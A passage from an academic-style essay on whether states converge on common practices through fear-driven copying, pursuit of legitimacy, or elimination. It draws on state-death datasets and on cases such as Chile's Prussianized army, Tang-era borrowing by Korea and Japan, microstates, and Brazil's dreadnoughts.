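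Meyer and colleagues also observe that women's enrollment in universities rose rapidly at about the same time in rich and poor countries, and in Western and Islamic ones. They conclude that only common world forces can explain this. This is weaker evidence that governments follow a shared model, because changes that reach many countries at once, such as cheaper contraception or more office jobs, might produce a similar pattern on their own.

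International bodies cannot get states to adopt every practice they promote. Meyer and colleagues report that UNESCO's efforts to have governments promote science failed until people came to see science as a source of national development. Governments wanted a reason that fitted goals they already professed. That reason concerned the results of science, so even here governments may have cared whether promoting it worked.

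### Whether fear is enough without elimination

In a 2015 article on micro-states, J. C. Sharman challenged theories that rely on fear. Their defenders tend to argue that although few states die, the others improve by learning from rivals. Sharman replies that this argument still depends on elimination. Theorists can safely assume that states learn accurately only where failure is often fatal, because elsewhere states that draw the wrong lesson survive.

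Fear gives a government a reason to look for the cause of a rival's success, but doesn't help it identify that cause. In 1871 an observer could have credited Prussia's victory to its general staff, conscription, railways, artillery or schools, or to French blunders, and a single war could not show which explanation was right. If the governments that guessed wrong had all been conquered, the remaining states would look as though they had learned the right lesson, but if those governments had all survived, their mistaken beliefs could have persisted.

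In a simple model, a tenth of the members of a population reconsider a practice each year after looking at their rivals, and they pick the better of two options 60% of the time. If no member ever fails, the share with the better practice settles at 60%, however much they fear failure. If instead 9% of those with the worse practice and 1% of those with the better one fail each year, and newcomers have the same mix of practices as the survivors, the share settles at about 75%. If the failure rates are a tenth as high, it settles at about 62%.

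Sharman's warning is therefore sound when learning is poor. Frequent elimination can then compensate for the poor learning. But elimination is unnecessary when learning is good. If members pick correctly 90% of the time, the better practice reaches 90% of them without a single failure. The claim that learning *depends* on elimination holds only if nothing else could make learning accurate.

Defenders of the fear theory can point to penalties short of elimination. A great power that loses a war may lose territory and rank. A firm may lose revenue, and Nelson and Winter's firms start searching long before they go bankrupt. Leaders may lose office even if their country survives, as Napoleon III did within two months of going to war with Prussia. A minister who expects to be dismissed after a defeat has good reason to study foreign armies.

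Wendt makes a related argument about states' identities and interests. He says that states not yet in danger can watch what happens to others and change in time, so imitation can transform a population within a generation, while selection would take many generations. A large number of survivors might thus learn from a few deaths. He also holds that states have died too rarely since 1648 for selection to matter much, so he gives imitation and learning the larger role.

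The reply explains the motive to learn. Whether these lesser penalties also make learning accurate depends on how often they occur and how closely they track the practice in question. A retailer that tries a rival's pricing in ten shops can compare their results with those of its other shops by the end of the month. A great power may fight only one major war in a generation, with different allies and weapons each time. Voters remove leaders over inflation and scandal as well as defeat, and the successor may leave the army unchanged. The reply is therefore much stronger for firms in fast-moving markets than for states, and Sharman's objection still largely holds against theories of military copying.

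The argument may be stronger than it looks, because acceptance can itself reduce the danger of conquest. Meyer and colleagues cite research by David Strang showing that countries almost never return to dependence once they are sovereign. If recognition protects weak states, the more completely a state is accepted, the less it needs to learn from those that win wars.

### What each motive predicts

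| | Copying from fear | Copying for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom they copy** | The rival with the best recent results, above all one that threatens them | Members with high standing, or a standard model that professions and international bodies promote |
| **When** | After a defeat or a fall in profits, or as a threat grows | When they seek recognition, money or a license, and more readily once most others have adopted |
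| **What changes first** | The work itself, as far as they can afford it | Formal structure, with the work following later or never |
| **Whether performance improves** | Yes, if they have found the real cause of the rival's success and can reproduce it | Not necessarily, though outside support should increase |

Many cases fit both columns, because the winner of a war also gains prestige. Wendt separates material success (power and wealth) from success in status, but notes that material success can be a source of status. What counts as success also changes over time. Conquest once brought a ruler glory but now makes his country a pariah. The most informative cases are those in which results and status diverge, such as a despised rival that keeps winning or an admired institution that performs badly. Coercion needs separate treatment, because an organization under orders adopts whatever practice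 its funder prefers, and the funder may not use that practice itself.

Timing can also show whether states copy out of fear or for acceptance. If they copy out of fear, exposed states should adopt a practice years before safe ones, provided they have the means. If they copy for acceptance, states facing very different levels of danger should adopt it at about the same time, often soon after joining an organization that recommends it. If DiMaggio and Powell are right that late adopters mostly want legitimacy, a practice should help the last adopters less, on average. A study confined to early adopters would then overstate how much the practice helps later ones.

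## How often states are eliminated, and which ones

Elimination can explain how the world's states came to be as they are only if states died often and badly run ones died more often than the rest. Scholars test both claims with lists of states and the dates they ended. One list implies an annual death rate about ten times as high as another.

### Fifty conquests

Most statistical research on the period since 1816 uses the list of states in Correlates of War's *State System Membership (v2024)*. To qualify before 1920, a country needed at least half a million people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal loosened the second requirement because critics thought it Eurocentric. She searched British and French archives for treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation. A treaty with either country was enough to put a polity on her list, as she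 explains in *State Membership in the International System*.

Scholars in this tradition use "state death" roughly as Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012) do in *When States Die*, to mean the formal loss of control over foreign policy. A country that an enemy occupies and an ally later frees counts as having died and come back to life. A country that merges peacefully into a larger one has also died. A revolution doesn't count as a death, however much it changes how the country works.

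About half the countries on the map in 1816 no longer exist, according to the publisher's summary of Fazal's *State Death* (2007). Sharman, whose objection to fear-based theories came up in the last section, reads the record very differently. He says that conquerors took 50 of the 206 states that have existed since 1816, and that only 15 of the 50 stayed dead. The two statements are compatible. Most of the 206 states began after 1816, many of them after 1945, when conquest had nearly stopped, so they dilute the losses among the original group. The half also includes states that merged without a fight. And Sharman's 15 leaves out countries such as Poland, which Germany and the Soviet Union divided in 1939 and which regained its independence after the war. (Summaries of Fazal's earlier article, from 2004, also give the number 50, but there it covers deaths of every kind among 202 states.)

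By Sharman's figures, more than one firm in ten dies each year, but fewer than one state in a thousand. Official statistics still roughly support the figure for firms. Britain's Office for National Statistics put the death rate of businesses at about 11% in 2023, and the US Census Bureau's rate for firms with employees is usually nearer 8%. Not all of these closures are failures, since some owners retire.

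The rate for states depends on which deaths one counts. The standard list contains roughly 15,000 state-years since 1816, where a state-year is one state existing for one year. Counting all 50 conquests gives about 3.3 deaths per thousand state-years, while counting only the 15 lasting ones gives about 1. Sharman's rate therefore describes permanent elimination. That is the right comparison for a theory in which a state's methods disappear with it, but it understates the danger to a government, because ministers in exile can't know whether anyone will liberate their country.

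### The states nobody counted

Ryan Griffiths and Charles Butcher argue that the standard list leaves out whole regions. In *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011*, Griffiths and Butcher (2013) dropped the requirement of relations with Britain and France and found 363 states between 1816 and 2011. The number of states fell from 134 in 1816 to its lowest point in 1912, with a steep drop in the mid-nineteenth century, and has grown since 1945. In *States and their International Relations Since 1816*, Butcher and Griffiths (2020) raised the total to 482, largely by cutting the minimum population from 100,000 to 10,000. For 1820, the standard list has 23 states, all in Europe and the Americas, while their latest book has about 219, according to Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*.

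Roughly 195 independent states exist today, so about 290 of the 482 on this wider list have ended. The average number existing at any time must be below 200 and is probably above 100, which gives between 20,000 and 40,000 state-years over two centuries. About 1% of states therefore ended each year, which is ten times the rate of lasting conquests on the standard list but about a tenth of the rate for firms.

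Butcher and Griffiths's *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* lists the 120 states added in the second version. All 120 came to an end, the last in 1944, although a few, such as Fiji and Tonga, later regained independence. This makes sense, because states that survived into the United Nations era were already on existing lists. Fifty-six of the 120 ended between 1880 and 1911, most of them in Africa and Southeast Asia. Griffiths (2025), in *Colonization*, calls the disappearance of such states perhaps the largest extinction of states in history.

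European empires did not cause all of these deaths. Siam crushed Vientiane in 1827, and the Zulu broke up the Ndwandwe kingdom around 1820. Twelve of the 120 were small German states that ended in 1866, most of them because they joined the confederation that Prussia formed after beating Austria. Hesse-Homburg had ended a few months earlier, when its ruling family died out. The two princes of Hohenzollern signed their territories over to Prussia in 1849. All of these count as state deaths, but at least the last three did not happen because a better-run state outcompeted a badly run one.

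A state's practices sometimes outlived it. Griffiths notes that colonial regimes sometimes governed through the institutions they found. But the way the eliminated states held territory mostly did disappear. According to Griffiths, most of them ruled through vassals who had considerable autonomy, and their authority faded with distance from the capital. Nearly all states today have sharp borders and claim equal authority everywhere inside them. Elimination may explain more of this change than of any other change in how states work, although the countries that became independent after 1945 also had to adopt the new form.

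Suppose half the members of a population use a better practice, those without it are three times as likely to die, and any newcomers have the same mix of practices as the survivors. The table shows how long elimination alone would take, at these death rates, to spread the practice to 90% of members.

| Population and kind of death | Deaths per year | Years from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, all closures | 10% | 20 |
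| States, wider list, all endings | 1% | 220 |
| States, standard list, all conquests | 0.33% | 660 |
| States, standard list, lasting conquests | 0.1% | 2,200 |

Threefold is a generous assumption, but even with it, a military or administrative method that spread across the world in fifty years can't have done so mainly by elimination, whichever list of states one uses. Wendt argues that states have died too rarely since 1648 for selection to matter much. This fits the countries on the standard list fairly well but is overstated for nineteenth-century Africa and Asia.

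### Recognition or arms

Recognition by other states may explain why so many of the uncounted states fell while most of the counted ones survived. In *Anomaly and commonplace in European political expansion*, Strang (1991) finds that polities the Western powers recognized as sovereign were much less likely to become colonies than those they did not. Strang doubts that the balance of power explains the difference. He attributes it to recognized states treating one another as members of a community and outsiders as open to colonization. Teorell (2017) holds that a state without recognition is in constant danger of extinction.

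Unrecognized polities may instead have been eliminated because they had worse weapons and smaller treasuries. *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016) compares non-European countries by how developed they were long before the main wave of colonization. Societies with a longer history of farming and statehood, and with more advanced technology in 1500, were less likely to become colonies, and those that were colonized usually lost their independence later. Distance from Europe, disease and latitude also mattered, though less consistently. The result held when the researchers used instrumental variables to guard against the possibility that something else had caused both early development and independence.

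This is good evidence that capacity mattered, but it doesn't rule out a role for recognition, because European governments tended to recognize the states they couldn't easily defeat. Ethiopia, for example, secured Italy's recognition of its full independence by destroying an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Looking at weak places that had recognition and strong ones that lacked it would help separate the two causes.

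Europe's colonies come close to the first kind. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, finds that between 1815 and 1914 European states never conquered territory from one another's formally established colonies, though they had fought over colonies in the previous century. Portugal was a weak power with large African colonies. In 1898 Britain and Germany secretly agreed on how to divide them if Portugal's finances collapsed, yet neither seized them. Neighboring African kingdoms had no such protection. Fear of a wider European war probably also helped Portugal, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of recognition, but the local balance of arms doesn't explain why Portuguese Angola was safer than its neighbors.

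The polities that became colonies can't alone show whether lacking recognition or lacking modern arms led to elimination, since most of them lacked both. Their lack of arms probably made them easy to conquer, and their lack of recognition probably meant that no other power objected. If so, many were eliminated for reasons that had little to do with how well they governed themselves.

### Whether the weak die first

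*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) uses event history analysis to estimate how much each characteristic of a state raised or lowered its risk of death. The data record whether each state died in each year. The analysis includes power and alliances, which realists would expect to matter, and an indicator for the years after 1945. Fazal hypothesized that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were more likely to die. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer state. Both might prefer to leave it alone, but neither can credibly promise to, which gives each a reason to take it first.

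Buffer states turned out to be significantly more likely to die than others. The relationship between power and survival was "tenuous".

These two results are awkward for the elimination view. A country cannot copy a neighbor's location, and removing countries for being in the wrong place does not improve anybody's methods. Such elimination is closer to the avalanche in Hodgson and Knudsen's reindeer story than to the wolverine. Poland, one of Fazal's cases, even suggests that reform can be dangerous for a buffer state. In May 1791 the Polish parliament adopted a constitution meant to strengthen a weak central government. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

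The small number of state deaths limits what one can conclude about the effect of power on survival. If half of all state-years belonged to weak states, and weak states died one and a half times as often as strong ones, about 30 of 50 deaths would be of weak states. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five even if strength made no difference. Data of this size could therefore fail to reveal a moderate effect of weakness.

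Researchers usually measure a state's power by adding up its population, industry and armed forces, so the measure mostly captures size. A large, badly run empire scores higher than a small, well-run republic. The elimination view is about whether good practices protect the states that have them, and size is only indirect evidence of that.

Douglas Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) deals with the shortage of deaths by widening the definition of a state to any set of state-like institutions that controls a populated territory, whether or not other governments recognize it. These "territorial contenders" include Somaliland, which has governed itself since 1991 with little recognition, and rebels who keep the government out of part of a country. Somalia died in 1991 under this definition, though it still appears on maps. The data go back to 1810 and contain far more deaths than those of earlier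 studies.

Using a larger set of state deaths, Lemke still finds that strength is unrelated to state death. He also finds that states that win conflicts do not survive longer. The finding that buffer states die more often holds up well. In his chapter on political geography, Lemke finds no support for the rival explanation that territorial disputes both turn states into buffers and cause their deaths. Buffers also lose more wars, which partly explains their higher death rate.

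Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, who studies conflict, notes in a short review of the book that defeat raises the risk of death. This need not contradict the finding about victories, because a state that wins a war may survive no longer than one that stays at peace, while a state that loses is worse off than both. Gleditsch also calls Lemke's definition of death unconventional, because it includes cases where a territorial contender replaces the government. If rebels from the provinces capture the capital and take over the government, Lemke records a death, whereas most people would say the country had changed rulers. His count therefore combines foreign conquest and civil war, and strength might protect a state from one but not the other.

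Two studies that used quite different definitions found the same result, so a large protective effect of size is unlikely. Neither study measures the quality of a state's institutions well enough to show that bad practices are harmless. But the claim that states with bad practices die more often still needs evidence, because the existing data link state death mainly to geography.

### The norm against conquest

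Violent state death almost ceased after 1945. Fazal credits a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and enforced. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, for example, an American-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months. Fazal warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed.

The political scientist Mark Zacher counted territorial conflicts between states over three and a half centuries. The table shows his figures, as reprinted by Goettlich, with percentages added in the last column.

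| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts that redistributed territory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% |

The percentage fell from about 80% to 30%, but the number of successful seizures changed less. Territory changed hands in about one conflict every five years between 1815 and 1917, and in about one every four and a half years after 1945. The risk to each state did fall, because there were many more states in the later period. People who say that conquest ended in 1945 are thinking of the conquest of whole countries.

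A 2020 article by Dan Altman centers on this distinction. Using a fuller list of conquest attempts, he found that states had largely stopped trying to conquer entire countries but still quite often seized small pieces of them. They tended to choose places with few people and no garrison, take them quickly, and hope that the owner would not think them worth a war. He concluded that the wish to avoid war is the main restraint on states, and that respect for borders as such restrains them less than the usual account claims. On that reading, conquest of whole states declined because it almost always means war, and it could return without any change in American values if governments came to expect that wars would be short and bring few losses.

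Lemke's chapter on the norm finds that state death became less likely after 1945, but only for territorial contenders. This is odd, since a norm among sovereign states ought to protect sovereign states. Lemke attributes the result to his sample, which leaves out developed countries. Without them, the usual finding that sovereign states became less likely to die disappears. One likely reason is that several of the violent deaths before 1945 were European states that Germany overran in the Second World War. If so, part of the norm's apparent effect comes from comparing later decades with a few exceptionally bad years in one region.

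Goettlich disputes other scholars' view that the norm against conquest did not exist before the First World War. He argues that nineteenth-century European law already restrained conquest. Governments recognized a right of territorial inviolability and protested at Prussia's conquests of 1864 and 1871. Bismarck, the Prussian leader, arranged for France to invade first, so that taking Alsace-Lorraine would look like the result of a defensive war. Europeans applied these rules to one another but not to the people they colonized, whom they classed as uncivilized.

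Goettlich's argument implies that the rules about which states may eliminate others have changed several times, and that the traits selection favors have changed with them. In 1890 it helped a state if Europeans considered it "civilized", while in 1990 a seat at the United Nations was enough. Goettlich expects Russia's war in Ukraine and American threats against Greenland and Panama to change how governments apply the rule more than to abolish it. He could be right, but hundreds of states died under the nineteenth-century version of the rule, so states left out of an altered rule might still be eliminated.

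He and Fazal agree that the ban on annexation has encouraged powerful states to replace foreign governments instead. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American administrators dissolved the army and the ruling party, but Iraq stayed on the usual lists of independent states. A count of state deaths leaves out cases like this, in which a state survives but has new practices forced on it.

### War and the European state

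People who say that competition removes weak states usually have early modern Europe in mind. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 polities in the sixteenth century and about 25 in 1975, a net loss of about 0.7% a year. He attributed the decline to war. A ruler who wanted a bigger army had to tax and borrow more, which required officials to assess land, collect money and keep accounts. These officials also gave the ruler firmer control over the territory, and the extra revenue paid for a still larger army. Neighbors that couldn't keep up lost land or disappeared.

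Tilly's account combines emulation and elimination. Some rulers changed their own states by building tax offices, and conquest removed the states of those who did not. His successors disagree about how much conquest there was and whether it favored large states.

In *War Trade and State Formation*, Hendrik Spruyt agrees that one form of authority won, writing that the European state displaced its rivals in Europe and then spread to the rest of the world. But in a 1994 book he had argued that victory in war did not fully explain this. The territorial state had competitors, such as the Hanseatic League, an association of trading cities around the North Sea and the Baltic. The League had no borders and no ruler who could bind its members, so kings found it hard to make agreements that all the cities would keep. Sovereign states preferred to deal with governments like themselves. Some cities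 then left for the protection of a prince, and city-states such as Venice lasted longer partly because other powers accepted them as sovereign. In Spruyt's account, selection happens through trade and diplomacy as well as war, and much of the change consists of people switching sides.

In 2017, Scott Abramson challenged the view that artillery and mass infantry doomed Europe's small states. He measured the number and size of European states from 1100 to 1790 and found that small ones continued to thrive long after the rise of both. They were most common where towns had grown rich. To test whether rich towns produced small states or the reverse, he used changes in climate that made some areas better able to feed a large population than others. Where the climate favored towns, small independent states followed. A rich city could hire soldiers or build walls, so it didn't need a large territory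 to survive.

Lars-Erik Cederman and three colleagues defended Tilly in 2023. They matched maps of state borders from 1490 to 1790 with data on wars, and examined Europe as a whole, individual states, and pairs of states. At all three levels, they found that war played a crucial part in the territorial expansion of European states.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns the typical state and the other concerns expansion. Suppose Europe starts with 100 states of equal size and five of them each conquer four neighbors. Eighty states remain, and 75 of them are exactly as large as before, so someone studying the typical state would report that small states were thriving. But the five conquerors have grown fivefold and hold a quarter of the land, so someone studying expansion would find that war explains all of it. Abramson's evidence counts against the claim that war had eliminated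 most small states by 1790, while Cederman and his colleagues show how the large states became large. Together, their evidence suggests that war in this period changed the sizes of states more than it changed which states existed, which makes it a case of differential growth as well as elimination.

Many of the missing states survived three centuries of frequent war and then disappeared in two short periods. Napoleon's victories led to the abolition of most of the small territories of the Holy Roman Empire within a few years after 1803, and Italian and German unification removed most of the rest between 1859 and 1871. These states disappeared when the great powers no longer protected them or kept one another from taking them. That pattern fits Fazal's emphasis on neighbors better than it fits a steady test of each state's efficiency.

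### Rank instead of survival

Rendall accepts that states rarely die but thinks the selection argument still holds. In his 2022 article, he proposes that selection among states acts on great-power rank. A reckless great power may keep its independence after a catastrophic war but still drop out of the small group whose behavior dominates world politics. As with Walmart and the corner shops, the important measure is how much of the world the followers of a practice control.

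The Correlates of War project also dates membership among the major powers, which allows a rough check. From 1816 to 2016, nine countries were major powers at some time, for a total of about 1,200 country-years. They lost that rank seven times: Russia in 1917, Austria-Hungary and Germany in 1918, France in 1940, Italy in 1943, and Germany again and Japan in 1945. That is about 0.6% a year, several times the rate of lasting conquest. Rendall is therefore right that demotion is the more common penalty. Several of the powers that realists consider reckless were also demoted, including Germany twice.

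All seven losses came from two world wars, so there are in effect only two observations for testing whether recklessness causes demotion. France and Russia lost their rank while fighting on what became the winning side, and both regained it within five years. Germany and Japan have been back on the list since 1991, and only Austria-Hungary and Italy never returned. The United States and China joined the list largely because they were huge and had industrialized, and prudence could not have put a country as small as Denmark on it.

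A demoted state also survives, so it can change its ways or have others change them. Germany and Japan became peaceful after 1945 because occupying armies, new constitutions and their own citizens remade them from within. Most of that change belongs in the second term of Price's equation. Rendall's revision explains reasonably well why the most powerful states at any moment are seldom the most reckless, and it makes the part of Waltz's theory about the distribution of power defensible. It is much less useful for explaining how practices became common among the other 180 or so states, since nearly all of them have survived and had no rank to lose.

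## Whether states copy what works

Copying makes states better at something only if governments can tell what works and then do it. Sharman, who doubts that states learn accurately when few of them die, sets out five conditions for useful learning:

- Feedback is frequent, so governments see the results of a practice many times.
- The environment changes slowly, so what worked last time still works.
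- Causes are clear enough for an observer to tell which practice produced the result.
- The people in charge have an incentive to get the answer right.
- They are able to implement what they have learned.

Preparing for war gives governments a strong incentive to copy what works, but it meets the first three conditions poorly. Suppose an army with a better system beats one without it 65% of the time. Someone who watches one war and picks the winner's system will be right 65% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, they would have to watch 17 such wars and pick the system that won most of them. At one major war every 25 years, that would take more than four centuries, and any way of organizing an army would be out of date by then.

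### The armies of Argentina, Brazil and Chile

Resende-Santos (2007), in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, tested his version of the fear theory on three South American countries that rebuilt their armies on European lines. Chile began in the 1880s. It had just beaten Peru and Bolivia, but the war showed how badly its army needed reform, and its leaders expected to fight Argentina next. In 1885 they hired a German captain, Emil Körner, who helped found a war academy, and Chile introduced conscription in 1900. Argentina opened a war college with German instructors in 1900 and introduced conscription in 1901. Brazil passed a conscription law in 1908 but did not draft anyone under it until 1916.

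In a review partly reprinted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), the historian Andrew Kirkendall says the book's main achievement is to show how far each country acted out of fear of the other two. Victory had made them less safe, because the land they took left their neighbors hostile. Fear explains why Chile, which expected a war soon, moved first, and why Argentina followed once it could afford to.

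The choice of model also fits the view that states copy what works. All three countries had admired the French army until Prussia defeated it in 1870–71. They had already modeled their navies on Britain's, so they were not simply devoted to one foreign culture. Many Argentines distrusted Germany because of its close ties to Chile, but their government still hired Germans.

Brazil was so slow because it lacked the ability to copy, not because it lacked fear. The first two presidents of the republic founded in 1889 were soldiers who knew how weak the army was, so they had an incentive to copy. But civilian politicians distrusted the military, and the national government was too weak to impose conscription on state governments that opposed it. Taliaferro's theory describes this kind of failure.

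It is harder to explain why Chilean soldiers adopted spiked helmets along with German drill, because the spike has no military use. The helmets are good evidence of copying, but not of the motive. The Chileans may have wanted the prestige of looking German. They may also have been unsure which parts of the Prussian system mattered and so copied all of it, as Intel does when it copies a factory. Or the German instructors, whose country's arms makers profited from the missions, may have recommended what they knew.

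Little is known about whether the reforms worked, because the three countries never fought one another afterward. The closest thing to a test was Chile's civil war of 1891, in which Körner joined the rebels and helped them win. But many of the rebels had modern repeating rifles, so we can't tell from the war what German training contributed. After Germany lost the First World War in 1918, Brazil hired a French mission in 1919, as one would expect of a state that copies winners. Argentina was still employing German advisers in the 1920s, which might have been sensible, because switching would have meant retraining a generation of officers.

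Kirkendall notes that the reforms, though introduced by civilian governments, also weakened civilian authority over the military in the long run. In 1930, Argentina's first successful military coup of the twentieth century brought to power José Félix Uriburu, a general who had trained in Germany and run the war college. A government that judges a foreign army by its victories is unlikely to foresee this loss of civilian control, because battlefield results don't show how such an army will behave in a country with weaker civilian institutions.

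Resende-Santos therefore makes a good case that threats led these states to look for a better army and affected whom they chose to copy, but he gives much less evidence about whether they found one.

### Korea and Japan without an arms race

In *State Formation through Emulation*, Huang and Kang offer early Korea and Japan as evidence that states in peaceful regions can copy on a large scale without being driven by fear. By the eighth century, Japan's imperial bureaucracy had a state council, eight ministries, 46 bureaus and more than 7,000 men. The court kept a census, collected taxes centrally, and had a legal code and a civil service examination, all on the model of Tang China. By comparison, the legal office of the Catholic Church in thirteenth-century Europe, which was advanced enough for kings to imitate, had only about 1,000 officials.

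Huang and Kang (2022), in *The Absence of Bellicist Pressures in State Formation, 400–800 CE*, find only one war involving China, Korea and Japan between the fourth and eighth centuries. It lasted from 660 to 668 and unified most of Korea under the kingdom of Silla. They argue that Korea and Japan were already building states before the war, even though for much of that time China was divided and posed no military threat to either. They find almost nothing in the historical record linking this state building to the war. Tilly's theory would predict a long military struggle behind such states.

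*State Formation in Korea and Japan, 400–800 CE* (2021) attributes the two countries' copying of Chinese institutions to prestige and domestic politics. It argues that these institutions gave rulers legitimacy in the competition between the court and the nobility. Buddhist monks, Confucian scholars and official embassies traveled between the countries and brought back the details.

The count of wars understates how violent the period was. It seems to cover only wars that drew in all three countries, but Korea then consisted of several kingdoms that often fought one another. In 475, for example, Koguryo captured the capital of its neighbor Paekche and killed the king. After the Sui dynasty reunified China, it sent enormous armies against Koguryo, starting in 598. The Tang attacked Koguryo again in 645. Weapons found in graves in southeastern Korea also suggest that warfare helped Silla form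 before the fifth century.

In *Critical Dialogue*, a 2023 exchange with Huang and Kang, Wang similarly objects that conquest clearly helped to make the Korean state, since Silla unified most of the peninsula by allying with Tang China and crushing its two rivals. Huang and Kang reply that all three kingdoms had sought China's support instead of uniting against it, contrary to balance-of-power theory. They add that Wang doesn't address their main claim, about how much these countries copied. Their reply defends their view of Chinese leadership well, but it doesn't show that war was unimportant to Silla.

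In 663 Tang and Silla forces destroyed a Japanese fleet sent to help the remnants of Paekche. Over the next few years Japan built fortresses along the likely invasion route. It ordered a national household register in 670 and issued comprehensive legal codes in 689 and 701. The historian Bruce Batten argued in 1986 that fear of invasion drove much of this. But Japan had adopted court ranks on a continental model in 603, well before this defeat, and it kept sending embassies to the Tang until the ninth century, long after the danger had passed.

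Fear probably sped up a process that had other causes. Fear may also explain some institutions better than others. Japan abolished its Chinese-style conscript army in most provinces in 792, when it no longer faced a serious foreign threat, but the court kept its ministries and ranks for centuries.

Wang also points out that Huang and Kang misdate some of the reforms that created the Chinese model. They say that Qin's main innovations came after it unified China in 221 BC, but the minister Shang Yang had reorganized Qin's economy and administration while it was still fighting six other kingdoms. After Qin conquered them, practices such as sending centrally controlled officials to run each county became national policy. Korea and Japan therefore copied a kind of state that war and elimination had helped to produce centuries earlier. They could adopt its institutions without fighting those wars,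 much as a late adopter can learn from other firms' bankruptcies.

Sharman's conditions apply differently here than in South America. A Japanese emperor could not easily learn whether Chinese ministries helped win wars, but he could see every year whether taxes arrived from the provinces and whether nobles obeyed his officials. If he wanted power over the nobility, he had quite good feedback. "Copying for prestige" and "copying what works" may therefore describe the same decision, since prestige helped make the institutions work for him.

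The results of copying depend partly on when a government copies. Wang notes that Japan borrowed most from China's Tang dynasty, when the aristocracy was still powerful and examinations were not yet the main route into office. Nobles soon took over Japan's examinations, which didn't last long. Korea borrowed heavily from the later Song dynasty, when the examinations had matured, and kept them for centuries.

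Huang and Kang say that the peoples of the Central Asian steppe copied so little from China because they had a distinct culture and wanted to preserve it. Wang finds this circular, because cultural similarity in Korea and Japan was a result of copying, so a lack of similarity can't explain why the steppe peoples didn't copy. A more testable explanation is that Chinese administration suited settled farmers. An official can register and tax a household that grows rice in the same field every year much more easily than one that moves with its herds.

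### Very small states

The number of very small countries has grown since 1945, even though they should be the most exposed to selection, because almost any neighbor could conquer them and one bad decision can ruin them. Sharman did fieldwork in Seychelles (a little over 100,000 people), St Kitts and Nevis (about 50,000) and Nauru (about 12,000). He argues that they have the standard institutions of a modern state because others expect a legitimate state to have them, not because competition forced them to adopt them.

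The histories of Nauru, Seychelles, and St Kitts and Nevis, all still members of the United Nations, show how much failure a state can now survive. Phosphate mining briefly made Nauru one of the richest countries in the world per person, but its government lost most of the money, and in 2005 creditors repossessed its national airline's only aircraft. Seychelles went through a coup in 1977, repelled a mercenary attack in 1981, and defaulted on its foreign debt in 2008. In a 1998 referendum, 62% of voters on Nevis chose independence from St Kitts, just short of the two-thirds the constitution required.

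These cases are strong evidence against the idea that the threat of elimination keeps every state's institutions efficient, but weaker evidence that small states don't copy what works. Nevis modeled its 1984 company law on Delaware's and its 1994 trust law on that of the Cook Islands, another small state with an offshore finance industry. St Kitts and Nevis began selling citizenship to investors in 1984, and several Caribbean neighbors later did the same.

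Nobody was about to conquer these islands, but the market for offshore services meets Sharman's conditions well. A government can count new registrations every month, read its rivals' laws, and pass a similar one within a year. The fees also give it a good reason to pay attention. It has no comparable way to find out whether its foreign ministry is the right size. The same government can thus learn well about company law and badly about everything else, and "does this state copy what works?" may be too broad a question. (A trust law that works for Nevis may also cost other countries tax revenue, so what spreads in this market need not be good for states in general.)

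### When knowing what works is not enough

Governments sometimes know exactly what they would like to copy. By 1945 it was clear that aircraft carriers had replaced battleships as the most important warships, but few countries have ever operated a full-sized carrier. Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains such cases with adoption-capacity theory, which considers how much money an innovation takes and how much an organization has to change to use it.

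Aircraft carriers require a lot of both money and organizational change. A navy has to pay for the ship and its aircraft, train pilots and deck crews for years, and promote officers who understand flying. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require less reorganization of the forces that will use them, so in Horowitz's theory money is the main obstacle. Suicide bombing is cheap, but a militant group may have to change how it recruits and what it asks of its members. Horowitz argues that older groups with settled methods found this hardest, which would help explain why some never adopted the tactic.

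Expensive innovations tend to favor states that are already rich and powerful, but innovations that require a state to reorganize can hurt a leading power, because its organizations are built around the methods that made it successful. States that can't adopt an innovation may look for an ally that has it or for a cheaper way to counter it.

Brazil's battleships illustrate both requirements. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, and its ten heavy guns and steam turbines made older battleships obsolete. Brazil, enriched by coffee and rubber, ordered similar ships from British yards and received the first in 1910, before most of the great powers had one. Within months the crews mutinied against flogging and trained the guns on Rio de Janeiro. The government gave in, then disabled the guns because it no longer trusted the sailors. Brazil had bought the technology without changing how its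 navy treated the men who operated it. Argentina and Chile, meanwhile, ordered their own dreadnoughts to keep up.

Horowitz's measures are open to dispute. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* describes his outcome as whether a state adopts an innovation, and by that measure the Brazilian navy's purchase might count as a success. Organizational flexibility is even harder to observe. Horowitz uses the age of militant groups as a proxy for it, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for security scholars, argue that size would be a better one. If they are right, his evidence on suicide bombing should be re-examined, though his basic claim that adoption takes money and reorganization doesn't depend on that evidence.

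Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that a third obstacle, the complexity of weapons, has grown over time. Many scholars thought latecomers have an advantage because they can use the leader's research without paying for it. This was roughly true of the Dreadnought. Germany, which had a large steel industry and good shipyards, commissioned a comparable ship within three years. But weapons have become much harder to copy since then. They report that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and that China was still struggling to match American fighters despite extensive espionage and decades of work.

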